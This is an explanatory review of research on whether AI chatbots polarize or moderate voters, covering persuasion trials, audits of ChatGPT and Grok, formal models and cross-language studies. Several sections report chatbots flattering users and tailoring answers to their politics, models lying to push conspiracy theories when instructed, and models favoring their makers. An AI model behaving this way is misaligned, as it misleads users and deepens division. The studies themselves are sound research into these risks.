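The absence of large effects is unsurprising given earlier research on campaigns. Simon and Altay cite a 2017 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, who combined 40 field experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had no effect, on average, on which candidate Americans chose in general elections. AI would have to reach and persuade voters far better than traditional campaigning does to have a noticeable effect. Campaigns also made little use of AI for persuasion in 2024, so we can't tell from that year's results what heavy use would do.

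A randomized trial would be much more informative than another election result. A campaign could choose at random which of its targeted voters a chatbot texts, then survey both groups, including people who never replied to the chatbot. That would measure the effect on all targeted voters, and a large enough trial could detect a shift too small to see in polls.

Such a trial should also measure how people feel about the other party, because polarization can change a lot without changing vote totals. If chatbots moved 5 percent of voters from left to right and another 5 percent from right to left, the totals would stay the same. The totals would also stay the same if chatbots changed nobody's vote but made every voter more hostile to the other side.

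## Does AI persuasion drive opponents apart or bring them closer?

AI persuasion can do either. In experiments, chatbots designed to reduce polarization brought Americans slightly closer to their opponents, and chatbots told to agree with everyone made people slightly more extreme. Ordinary chatbots tend to side with the user, but the evidence that this drives people apart is weak.

Persuasion moves people, while polarization is the distance between them. Suppose that one camp averages 30 on a 100-point scale of support for a policy, the other averages 70, and chatbots move everyone by 5 points:

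| | First camp | Second camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| Both camps move the same way | 35 | 75 | 40 |
| Each camp moves toward the other | 35 | 65 | 30 |
| Each camp moves away from the other | 25 | 75 | 50 |

Equally persuasive chatbots can leave the gap between opponents unchanged, or shrink or widen it by a quarter. So an experiment in which a chatbot moves people by 5 or 10 points doesn't show whether chatbots would polarize a country.

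That depends on who hears which arguments. In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, an AI argued for either Harris or Trump, and it mostly changed the minds of people who opposed its candidate. If voters usually talked to a chatbot that favored the other side, the two camps would move closer together. If they talked only to chatbots that favored their own side, hardly anyone would move toward the other camp.

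The gap in the table is also only a gap in views, and affective polarization can change without it.

### Chatbots designed to reduce polarization

In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, Walter (2025) tested whether a chatbot could persuade people to take more moderate views. In the first of two trials, 811 Americans rated how much the next administration should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). Walter treated 4, keeping support at its current level, as the unpolarized answer and excluded people who chose it. Some participants then spent about six minutes with a chatbot that tried to persuade them to choose 4. The others talked to a chatbot instructed to validate their opinions and leave them more confident.

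The persuasive chatbot narrowed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' average answers by 15 percent, from 1.86 points to 1.58. In the comparison group, the gap went from 1.80 to 1.84. The difference between the groups is statistically significant, although most people in both gave the same answer as before. A month later, in a disguised follow-up survey, people who had talked to the persuasive chatbot were still closer to the middle answer than the comparison group.

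Walter admits that the choice of middle answer is debatable. Keeping support at its current level was itself a policy with supporters and opponents, so the chatbot was promoting that policy as well as reducing polarization. A party could use the same method to promote its own position by calling it the center.

The persuasive chatbot did not make people feel warmer toward those who disagreed with them about Ukraine, though they said they understood such people better. They enjoyed the conversation less and trusted the chatbot less than people whose chatbot had validated them.

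In the second trial, 838 Americans considered whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. Some talked to a chatbot, some talked to a person who could earn a bonus for changing their mind, and some read a list of the arguments. On a seven-point scale, people moved 0.14 points closer to the middle after talking to the chatbot, 0.10 after talking to the person and 0.24 after reading the list. These differences could be due to chance, but there is no sign that people needed to talk to an AI to move closer to the middle.

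Some of the movement in the second trial may reflect random changes in people's answers rather than persuasion. Walter again excluded people who started in the middle, and random changes among the rest would tend to look like moderation. For example, someone who picks 7, the top of the scale, on a whim can only pick the same answer or a lower one next time. This time every group also received some kind of argument, so there was no comparison group without one.

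In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) had 469 of 527 American participants argue with a chatbot about a topic such as voting by mail. Some defended their own position while the chatbot argued against it, and others argued against their own position.

Defending one's own position reduced polarization more than playing devil's advocate did. The researchers had expected the opposite, because playing devil's advocate had worked well in classroom debates. Defending one's own position reduced the difference in how people saw their own side and the other by 0.21 SD more, and moved their views toward the other side by 0.20 SD more. This is probably because people who defended their own position heard the opposing arguments from the chatbot, while devil's advocates had to think of those arguments themselves.

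It is much less clear that the AI was necessary. Only 58 people wrote an essay without a chatbot, some defending their own position and others arguing against it. Among people who defended their own position, hostility fell by 0.33 SD more with a chatbot than with an essay, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.058). With both kinds of argument combined, the chatbot had no clear advantage over an essay. People who defended their position against a chatbot also ended up 0.35 SD less supportive of democratic norms than the essay writers who defended theirs. With so few essay writers, none of these comparisons is very reliable.

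### Changing feelings without changing minds

A chatbot can make people less hostile to the other party without persuading them of anything. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) asked 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to choose an issue and describe their position on it. Each person then discussed it with a chatbot that spoke as a supporter of either their own party or the other one, and either agreed or disagreed with them.

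People usually expect their own party's supporters to agree with them and the other party's supporters to disagree. The researchers thought that breaking this expectation would reduce polarization. They compared each group with people whose chatbot belonged to their own party and agreed with them:

- When the chatbot belonged to the other party but agreed, affective polarization was 5.3 points lower, mainly because people felt warmer toward the other party.
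- When the chatbot belonged to their own party but disagreed, affective polarization was 3.1 points lower, mainly because people felt cooler toward their own party.

The average had been 47.5 points before the conversations. The conversations reduced affective polarization but hardly changed people's own positions on the issue. When 1,627 of the participants answered another survey at least four weeks later, the reduction had disappeared.

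Everyone in the experiment talked to a chatbot, so the results don't show what would have happened without one. A chatbot that shared people's party and opinions might have made them more polarized, which would explain part of the difference.

In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler approach, in which a chatbot played a typical supporter of the other party. One advantage is that people are more willing to talk to a chatbot than to a real opponent. The researchers offered 608 Americans a choice between a three-minute conversation about immigration and some time contemplating their own death. On average, people found talking to a human opponent as unpleasant as contemplating death for 9.7 minutes, and talking to a chatbot as unpleasant as contemplating it for 5.1 minutes.

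In a later experiment with 679 Democrats, some talked for ten minutes about environmental policy with a chatbot that played a Republican. Afterward, they rated Republicans 29 out of 100, compared with 17 among Democrats who had debated cats and dogs with a chatbot. Much of the improvement seems to come from correcting Democrats' mistaken beliefs about Republicans' views. Democrats in another of the studies thought the average Republican opposed environmentally friendly shopping, when in fact the average Republican mildly supported it. The chatbot also understated how green Republicans are, but by less than the Democrats did.

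The conversations changed what people did as well as what they said. After five minutes with a chatbot from the other party, 67 percent of people chose to talk to a real opponent rather than contemplate death, compared with 61 percent of those who had discussed cats and dogs. But most of the warmth was gone within a week. In a final experiment with 1,104 Democrats, the effect fell from 0.46 SD to 0.05 SD, and the remaining effect could be due to chance.

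The improvement in feelings toward the other party faded within weeks, while some of the change in people's views on Ukraine lasted at least a month. Voters would probably have to keep agreeing to these conversations with a chatbot to stay warm toward the other party.

### Chatbots that agree with the user

The main reason to expect AI persuasion to drive opponents apart is sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with users and flatter them. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* traces it to training. Developers have people rank a model's answers, people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and the model learns to produce more of those. A chatbot that tells both liberals and conservatives they are right could push each side further from the center.

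*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Some chatbots were instructed to validate the person's views and others to challenge them. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot made people's views 2.7 percentage points more extreme than those of a comparison group and made people 4.0 points more certain. The challenging chatbot made views 2.3 points less extreme.

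If both camps in the earlier example became 2.7 points more extreme, the gap between them would grow from 40 points to about 45. The challenging chatbot would shrink it to about 35. These are modest effects from brief conversations, but people might have such conversations every day.

When the researchers separated the two parts of sycophancy, one-sided facts changed people's views, while validation alone did not make views more extreme and mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. This fits the evidence that chatbots persuade mainly by supplying information.

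The researchers also included a chatbot without special instructions. They expected it to make views more extreme, but it had no significant effect. Similarly, in Walter's comparison group, six minutes with a chatbot told to validate people barely changed the gap between liberals and conservatives.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found that ordinary sycophantic advice can bring people closer together. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. People first said which way they were leaning, then either decided on their own or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding.

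The chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the arguments it raised supported the person's initial leaning. But people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they would have without the chatbot, about a fifth of the distance between them. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 percent had predicted that the chatbot would push people apart.

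The researchers also tested a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic, which raised the share of supporting arguments to 77 percent. The added sycophancy removed nearly all of the convergence seen with the ordinary chatbot, but it didn't push people apart.

The researchers think the ordinary chatbot brought people together mainly by giving them useful information. People converged more when it stated more facts or raised a larger share of opposing arguments. It also made them more accurate on questions with a correct answer. People may also learn to discount praise from a chatbot, as they do from a salesman. Those who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who used it less often.

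Only a few of the 30 decisions were political. One concerned a policy that would raise household incomes by $5,000 but cause 10 percent inflation, and another involved redistributing prize money. Neither is a partisan issue like gun control. Most Americans have heard the arguments about guns many times, so a chatbot has less to teach them, and changing sides could mean disagreeing with their friends. This may be why ordinary chatbots narrowed the gap on these decisions but not on the political topics that Rathje, Ye and colleagues studied.

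Ordinary chatbots may also do more harm when people can't tell what the answers leave out. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to work out a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An ordinary chatbot behaved much like one told to confirm their guesses, and people grew more confident during the task.

### Do people want a chatbot that agrees with them?

Companies have a reason to make chatbots more sycophantic if customers like it, but the evidence on what customers want is mixed. Rathje, Ye and colleagues found that people preferred chatbots that validated them to ones that challenged them, and often chose to talk to the validating ones. People also thought the validating chatbots were unbiased and the challenging ones were highly biased.

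Conlon and Schwardmann compared an ordinary chatbot with an even more sycophantic one, which people found less useful and less enjoyable. The two results are compatible, because people may dislike a chatbot that argues with them without wanting more agreement than they already get. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models from 17 companies and found that all were sycophantic but had not become more so since 2024.

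When people can choose a chatbot by its politics, many choose one that shares theirs. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), 89 percent of liberals chose a left-leaning chatbot and 64 percent of conservatives chose a right-leaning one. The remaining conservatives chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did three quarters of moderates. If people choose this way outside experiments, liberals would hear fewer opposing arguments than conservatives would.

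### What ChatGPT told voters in 2026

ChatGPT can remember earlier conversations and tailor its replies to them, so people can get different answers without choosing a partisan chatbot. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit of this tailoring in the last four days before the 2026 midterms. The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races: Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine.

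Each person's browser sent the same kinds of election questions, such as "How have the tariffs affected the country?", through their own ChatGPT account. It sent each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. The repeats were needed because ChatGPT can answer the same question differently each time. Two AI models from different companies then scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to Republicans). Neither model was told whether memory had been on.

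With memory on, ChatGPT's answers moved toward the user's own side by 0.10 SD on average. That is a little under 0.1 points on the rating scale, so memory would move the answers given to Democrats and Republicans less than 0.2 points further apart. The tilt came from what the answers emphasized, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. When users asked for voting advice, only 2 of 576 answers contained an outright recommendation.

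The tilt is small, and the results are preliminary. The audit measured what ChatGPT wrote, not whether it changed anyone's views. It may also understate how much answers differ in everyday use, because the researchers wrote the questions. A Republican who asks why the tariffs are working and a Democrat who asks why they are failing would probably get more different answers than two people who ask the same question.

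Chatbots may also agree with users more as a conversation gets longer. In *AI Pandering* (2026), researchers had AI models pose as users with different politics and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved toward the simulated user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, and moved most when that view was extreme. They also recommended different news sources to users with different politics. Simulated users may express their politics more consistently than real people, so these figures probably overstate how often chatbots shift toward real users' views.

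### More partisan but more polite

Chatbots can also affect politics through what people write with their help. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analyzed millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. After the release, liberal users' comments became more liberal and conservative users' more conservative. The change was large enough to move a typical user into the most extreme 30 percent of their own side. Comments also became less hostile and less toxic.

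The researchers think sycophancy explains the shift in ideology. Comments that an AI had probably helped to write tended to echo the post they replied to. This made replies to political allies more partisan and replies to opponents more moderate, but the effect on replies to allies was stronger. The shift was concentrated among occasional commenters, whose writing also showed the most signs of AI help. Manners improved more broadly, including in comments that people had probably written themselves.

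The study has no comparison group, because ChatGPT became available to everyone at once. The researchers tested other explanations, including the 2022 midterms, and think they are unlikely. But they measured ideology by how closely a comment's wording matched speeches in Congress. If ChatGPT makes people sound more like politicians, their comments could score as more partisan even if their opinions stayed the same.

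### Do chatbots pull people toward the center?

Some writers expect chatbots to undo the damage they attribute to social media. The best-known version of this argument is John Burn-Murdoch's *Financial Times* column "Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite" (March 28, 2026). In an extract quoted in Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026), he argues that the printing press and TikTok gave radical voices a larger audience, while the high cost of running radio and television let experts and elites dominate them. He thinks chatbots are more like television.

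Dan Williams, who doubts that social media is the main cause of polarization, had made a similar argument a few weeks earlier. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes him as saying that chatbots "shift influence back towards expert opinion". The reasoning is that millions of people who used to get political claims from whoever was most entertaining now ask the same few models, whose answers mostly repeat expert opinion.

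Burn-Murdoch tested the idea with simulated users. According to a critique by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), he had AI models play people with different political views, based partly on survey data, and discuss politics with ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. Language Log identifies the survey as the Cooperative Election Study, which covers American voters. He then calculated each user's new position as a weighted average:

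new view = 0.8 × user's original view + 0.2 × chatbot's view

With this formula, the result depends almost entirely on whether the chatbot tells everyone the same thing:

| What the chatbot tells the two camps | First camp (starts at 30) | Second camp (starts at 70) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to both | 34 | 66 | 32 |
| 40 to both | 32 | 64 | 32 |
| 30 to the first, 70 to the second | 30 | 70 | 40 |
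| 20 to the first, 80 to the second | 28 | 72 | 44 |

The formula assumes that people will move toward the chatbot's answers, so the gap between the two camps shrinks whenever the answers they get are closer together than their own views. The exercise can show what chatbots say to different people, but not whether those people are persuaded.

Rosen-Birch's strongest objection is to that assumption. Burn-Murdoch based the 20 percent weight on the large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which chatbots tried to persuade people. A chatbot that merely answers a question probably changes people's views much less, and Rathje, Ye and colleagues found no significant effect from a chatbot without special instructions. Rosen-Birch also points out that AI models simulating users may not react as people do.

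Rosen-Birch's other main objection is that Burn-Murdoch ignored sycophancy. Sycophancy matters, but it has to be quite strong to reverse the result. A chatbot could lean toward each user, giving the first camp an answer of 40 and the second an answer of 60, and the gap between the camps would still shrink from 40 to 36. CITP's audit suggests memory alone adds only a small difference between what Democrats and Republicans hear. The conversations in *AI Pandering* suggest the difference could be much larger when users keep making their politics clear.

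The argument also treats expert opinion as moderate, which it isn't always. On vaccine safety, experts are nowhere near halfway between the two sides. On abortion, much of the disagreement is about values, which experts can't settle. Chatbots are therefore more likely to bring people together on facts than on values.

Even a chatbot that narrows the gap may seem unfair to one side. If it tells everyone the answer is 40, the first camp moves by 2 points and the second by 6. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites research in which most models leaned left on political questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. If conservatives believe that a chatbot leans left, they may trust it less or switch to one that agrees with them, and the two camps would no longer hear the same thing.

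### Evidence from one country

Walter, Kim, Lira Luttges, Zhu, Conlon and their colleagues all studied Americans, as did CITP. The research on Swiss referendums is an exception, but it tested how AI models vote rather than how chatbots affect voters.

Some of these results may depend on American politics. Kim and colleagues reduced hostility by surprising people with an opponent who agreed with them. In Germany, where rival parties often govern together, such agreement might surprise people less. The conversations that Lira Luttges and colleagues designed worked partly because Democrats were so wrong about what Republicans think, and people elsewhere may be better or worse informed about their opponents.

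A country with many parties also has several political divides. A chatbot that moved German Greens and Christian Democrats closer together on immigration could leave both further from supporters of the AfD. If a chatbot tailors its answers to each user's politics, it might give voters five or six versions of the news instead of two.

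## Would AI amplify existing divisions or create new ones?

AI persuasion seems more likely to amplify a country's existing divisions than to create new ones, although nobody has measured either effect. Parties would mostly use chatbots to pursue conflicts they already have, and some chatbots adapt their answers to the user's politics. Chatbots can change people's minds about unfamiliar questions, but this creates a new political division only if people move in different directions and care who is on the other side.

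### What each hypothesis predicts

A simple model separates the two hypotheses:

change in polarization = other causes + (b + g × existing division) × exposure

Polarization here is a country's average thermometer gap, and existing division is that gap before chatbots arrived. Exposure is the share of the population that regularly discusses politics with chatbots, from 0 to 1. Other causes are everything else that affects polarization, such as recessions or a new radical right party. b is the effect full exposure would have in a country with no existing division, and g is how much each point of existing division adds to that effect.

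Chatbots amplify existing divisions if g is above zero. If g is close to zero, they have about the same effect everywhere, as Boxell and colleagues assumed for the internet in their simple model. If g is below zero, they do the least harm, or the most good, where people are most divided.

Suppose that one country starts with a gap of 20 points and another with a gap of 50, and that half the people in each come to discuss politics with chatbots. The chatbots would change the gaps as follows:

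| | Country starting at 20 points | Country starting at 50 points |
|---|---|---|
| Same effect everywhere (b = 7, g = 0) | +3.5 | +3.5 |
| Amplification (b = 0, g = 0.2) | +2 | +5 |
| Amplification with a calming effect (b = −6, g = 0.2) | −1 | +2 |

In the last row, the same chatbots reduce polarization in the less divided country and increase it in the more divided one. A researcher who averaged the two countries would find a rise of half a point and might conclude that chatbots have little effect.

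The total change in each country can't show which row is right, because it also includes the other causes. If the gap grew by 2 points in the milder country and 5 in the more divided one, chatbots might have amplified existing divisions, or they might have added 2 points in both countries while a bitter election added 3 more in the more divided one. Researchers would have to compare people with more and less exposure to chatbots within each country. If full exposure turned out to add 4 points in the milder country and 10 in the more divided one, g would be the 6-point difference in effect divided by the 30-point difference in existing division, or 0.2.

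Two countries would not be enough, though, because the more divided one might also have winner-take-all elections or weak public broadcasters, and either could be the reason chatbots had more effect there. The trial would also need a large sample. If individual gaps vary as much as they did among Americans in 1978, a trial in two countries would need about 10,000 people to have an 80 percent chance of telling a 2-point effect from a 5-point one. Measuring people's feelings both before and after the trial would reduce that number.

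If AI created new divisions, people would split over questions that did not divide the parties before. For example, if half of each party's supporters came to despise the other half over a universal basic income, a party thermometer would not detect it. To find such a division, researchers would have to ask about many issues, including ones that politicians ignore, and ask how people feel about those who disagree with them, as Vorländer and colleagues did in Germany. They would then have to check whether the two sides had heard different things from chatbots.

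### Do chatbots exaggerate the differences between users?

Whether chatbots amplify divisions depends partly on what they tell people with different politics. In John Burn-Murdoch's formula, a user's new view is 80 percent their old view and 20 percent the chatbot's. If a chatbot told everyone the same thing, the gap between two camps would shrink by a fifth, which is 4 points in a country with a gap of 20 and 10 points in a country with a gap of 50. If it exaggerated each user's views, doubling their distance from the center, both gaps would grow by a fifth.

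This calculation concerns ideological polarization, and the 20 percent weight is probably too high for ordinary conversations. But it shows why the same technology could have a larger effect in more divided countries, where a chatbot that exaggerates people's differences would start with larger ones.

How chatbots respond to a user's politics varies by company and topic. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* describes 7,500 conversations in which scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked one of six AI systems a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with every kind of user, and Google's Gemma refused to take a position with anyone. Grok agreed with conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude gave an opinion to strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and to almost nobody else, but did not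 adapt that opinion to please them. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems kept the same position with every user.

Under the formula, a chatbot that only agreed with users would not change the gap. But an agreeable chatbot may also give users one-sided facts, which made people more extreme in the experiments on sycophancy.

Chatbots can also adapt to a user's politics on subjects the user has never mentioned. In the same audit, Grok inferred people's general ideology and tailored its answers on gun control to it. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) describes a smaller test in which researchers gave ChatGPT statements typical of Republicans or Democrats, then asked eight questions on other topics. ChatGPT tailored its answers to the politics it had inferred, and once recommended going to church. If many people received answers like this, supporters of the two parties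 could come to disagree about things that had never been political, which would be partisan sorting along the existing party divide.

### Do parties in divided countries have more reason to use AI?

A party in a divided country may have more to gain from using chatbots to attack its rivals, because its supporters already dislike those rivals and the party is less likely to need them as coalition partners.

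However, AI persuasion may also work less well in a divided country. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, Americans shifted less than a third as much as Canadians and Poles. A party that can't win over opponents could use chatbots to get its own supporters to vote, but in the American experiment, chatbots raised supporters' stated likelihood of voting by only 2 to 3 points. Parties in divided countries may therefore put more effort into AI persuasion but get less from it, and it isn't clear which matters more.

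Kunievsky's mathematical model gives a different reason to expect AI to amplify divisions. The model treats an even split over policy as maximum polarization. A single elite benefits from a divided public because it can then switch policies with little persuasion. But to enact an unpopular policy, the elite must first raise support to half the public, and that has to be worth the effort.

For example, suppose the policy is worth 100 to the elite and moving opinion by x percentage points costs x²/4. Moving it by 20 points costs 100, so an elite that considers only the current period will overturn an opposing majority of up to 70 percent. If AI cuts the cost to x²/16, the elite can afford to move opinion by 40 points and will overturn a majority of up to 90 percent.

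When persuasion is expensive, the elite pushes opinion toward an even split only where the public is already fairly divided. This is a kind of amplification. As persuasion becomes cheaper, the elite also starts to divide publics that used to agree, which is closer to creating new divisions. The elite intervenes more if it cares more about the policy or expects to stay in power longer.

Rivalry can reverse the result. Suppose that two elites with opposite goals take turns in power, and that persuasion again costs x²/4. The governing elite knows that its rival will later overturn any majority below 70 percent, the point at which the cost becomes too high. It may therefore try to unite the public behind a policy, if the future benefit covers the cost. If persuasion costs only x²/16, it needs a 90 percent majority to be safe. Below x²/25, even unanimous support is not safe, because it is worthwhile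 for the rival to move opinion by the full 50 points.

Kunievsky also used a computer to solve a version of the model in which the two elites alternate for 600 periods. When persuasion was expensive, they often left a united public alone. When it was very cheap, opinion converged on an even split, because each elite would overturn any majority the other built.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that opinion stays where an elite puts it until someone moves it again. In experiments, most of the effect of a conversation with AI disappeared within months. An elite would have little reason to pay to divide the public now if it expected opinion to drift back before it needed to change policy. The model also assumes that only the governing elite can persuade people, whereas real opposition parties campaign constantly.

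*AI and Social Media* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Siderius, 2025) models platforms that use AI to choose what people see. In the model, polarization grows in two ways. First, a platform keeps people's attention by showing them posts they agree with, so voters hear fewer opposing arguments and move apart, and the parties follow them. Second, when parties compete, their demand for targeted advertisements makes advertising more profitable for the platform than subscriptions. The advertisements push voters further apart, and the parties follow. If one party dominates, the platform earns more from subscriptions, and the polarizing effect disappears.

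In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the same technology would have different effects in different countries because the platform's business depends on how closely the parties compete. The model would apply to chatbots only if their owners came to rely on political advertising. Rivalry creates the market for divisive advertisements in this model, whereas in Kunievsky's model, rivals sometimes unite the public because they want a lasting majority. Neither model uses data on real countries, so they explain why leaders and companies might amplify divisions but not whether they do.

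### Can AI turn people against each other over something new?

Chatbots seem to move people most on unfamiliar questions. In Lin and colleagues' research, chatbots moved Americans much further on a ballot measure about psychedelics than on the choice between Harris and Trump. This makes it more plausible that AI would create new divisions, since people have often thought little about issues that have never divided the parties.

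The same may be true of false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Each person then discussed it with a chatbot told to argue for or against it. The table shows the results for chatbots told to argue for the conspiracy. The researchers measured belief on a scale from 0 to 100 and allowed every chatbot to lie except the one they told to be accurate.

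| Chatbot | Change in belief (points) | Share of claims that were false |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 4% |

GPT-4o was about as good at persuading people to believe a conspiracy theory as at persuading them not to. The standard version reduced belief by 12.9 points when it argued against the theory. People who heard the case for the theory rated the chatbot's arguments as stronger and said they had learned more than people who heard the case against it.

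Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its persuasive effect by about two thirds when it argued for a conspiracy, but hardly changed it when it argued against one. Part of the reason for the drop is that in about 15 percent of conversations it failed to make the case for the conspiracy, and often argued against it instead. Even when it did make the case, it was less persuasive than without the instruction. But it could still mislead people with true statements, by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context.

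GPT-5.2 mostly ignored its instructions and argued against the conspiracy, so people ended up believing it less. Claude Opus 4.6 received the same instructions, but its effect differed from GPT-5.2's by 37 points. If someone used several companies' chatbots to spread a rumor, people could end up disagreeing about it because they used different chatbots.

Such a disagreement would not necessarily follow party lines. Costello and colleagues found that party, ideology, religiosity, race and age did not reliably predict how much people changed their views. Trust in AI was the best predictor. This is some of the best evidence that AI could create a new division.

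Still, a new belief is not enough to create a political division. People who came to believe a conspiracy theory were hardly more willing to post about it. Among those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4, the share who would post in support of the conspiracy rose by about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. After chatbots argued against conspiracies, that share fell by 24 points. A political camp needs members who recognize each other, and people who keep a belief to themselves can't easily find others who share it.

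Corrections also worked. In the first experiment, a second conversation that rebutted the chatbot's false claims reduced belief by 19.2 points, leaving people more skeptical than they were at the start. But the correction came immediately, from a chatbot set up to rebut those specific claims, and ordinary users rarely get that. The experiments included only people who were unsure, so they don't show whether a chatbot could move committed believers or skeptics.

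### Do users of different chatbots learn different things?

People could also divide along new lines if chatbots from different owners regularly gave them different accounts of politics. Chatbots' answers do differ in some ways. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested whether models go easier on their own makers when asked about corporate controversies. On a scale where 0 means no favoritism and 1 means that a model is entirely favorable to its maker and entirely unfavorable to other companies, xAI's models scored 0.15.

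*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) compared six chatbots on the issues in Sweden's 2026 election. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. GPT was more neutral, and Grok differed on several statements about migration, crime and gender. All except Grok came closest to the Social Democrats, Sweden's largest party. Grok was equally close to the Social Democrats and the Moderates, the prime minister's party on the right.

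Other research finds even less variety. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which tested models on 48 Swiss referendums, found that models from five countries held much the same abstract political position. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Chinese and ten American models on two surveys of moral and social values. All twenty answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, and asking in Chinese made only a slight difference.

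If most models agree, choosing a different chatbot will seldom give someone a different view of politics. A bias shared by all the models is more likely to push everyone the same way. That would not split the public, but it could change results, since 8 of the 48 Swiss referendums had margins of less than 3 points.

This could change quickly, because an owner can alter a model at any time. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compared two versions of Grok and found that the newer one had stopped agreeing with liberals about abortion but still agreed with conservatives. The effect of such changes would depend on how people chose their chatbots. If conservatives chose Grok for its politics, the changes would amplify the existing party divide. If people used whichever chatbot came with their phone or their employer's software, any new split would cut across the parties.

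### Do people get different answers in different languages?

The language a model writes in can affect its slant more than the choice of model. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. For each topic, a model wrote passages supporting each side and passages that were supposed to be neutral. The researchers then measured where the neutral passages fell between the two sides. Language accounted for 62 percent of the systematic variation in position, and the choice of model for 12 percent.

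But the systematic part accounted for only 12 percent of the variation. The other 88 percent came from how the researchers worded each request. No language leaned the same way on every topic. And because the researchers translated the prompts only once, some of the apparent effect of language might come from particular translations.

AI models' answers often differ between languages in ways that match existing conflicts between countries. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, asked GPT, Claude and Gemini to rate ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine in 112 languages. Average agreement was higher for the pro-Ukrainian statements in every language, but the gap was 70 points in Ukrainian and 45 in Russian. Answers favored Ukraine less in the languages of countries where people viewed Russia more favorably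 (a correlation of 0.57), and more in the languages of countries that had given Ukraine more aid relative to the size of their economies.

On other disputes, a model's answer can reverse when the language changes. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on seven issues involving countries with different languages, including the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. In 36.7 percent of cases, a model's answers in the two languages supported opposite sides.

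Governments may shape some of what models say, because models learn from text that state media publish. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that models were more favorable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, though this is only a correlation. They also found that commercial models described China's institutions and leaders more positively in Chinese than in English, and they warn that such results give governments another reason to control the media.

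None of these studies measured whether the answers changed anyone's views. If they did, the main effect would be wider disagreement between countries, because most people within a country share a language. Countries with several languages are more at risk of internal division. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* found that language hardly affected the politics of GPT-5.4 or Claude, but that Mistral's changed most in Romansh and Llama's in Italian, both national languages of Switzerland. In Belgium or Spain, where language already divides people politically, such differences would amplify that division.

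### Could AI itself become a party issue?

AI may create a new division by becoming an issue that parties fight over. Axios (2026) reports that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. Shortly before the midterms, *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) described a $4 million Democratic advertising campaign that used anxiety about AI against Republicans in key House races. *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Democrats were also preparing to use that anxiety in the next presidential election.

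The public was less divided than this suggests. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 percent of Americans held that view in October. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, describes a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But people were split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries, and Donald Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

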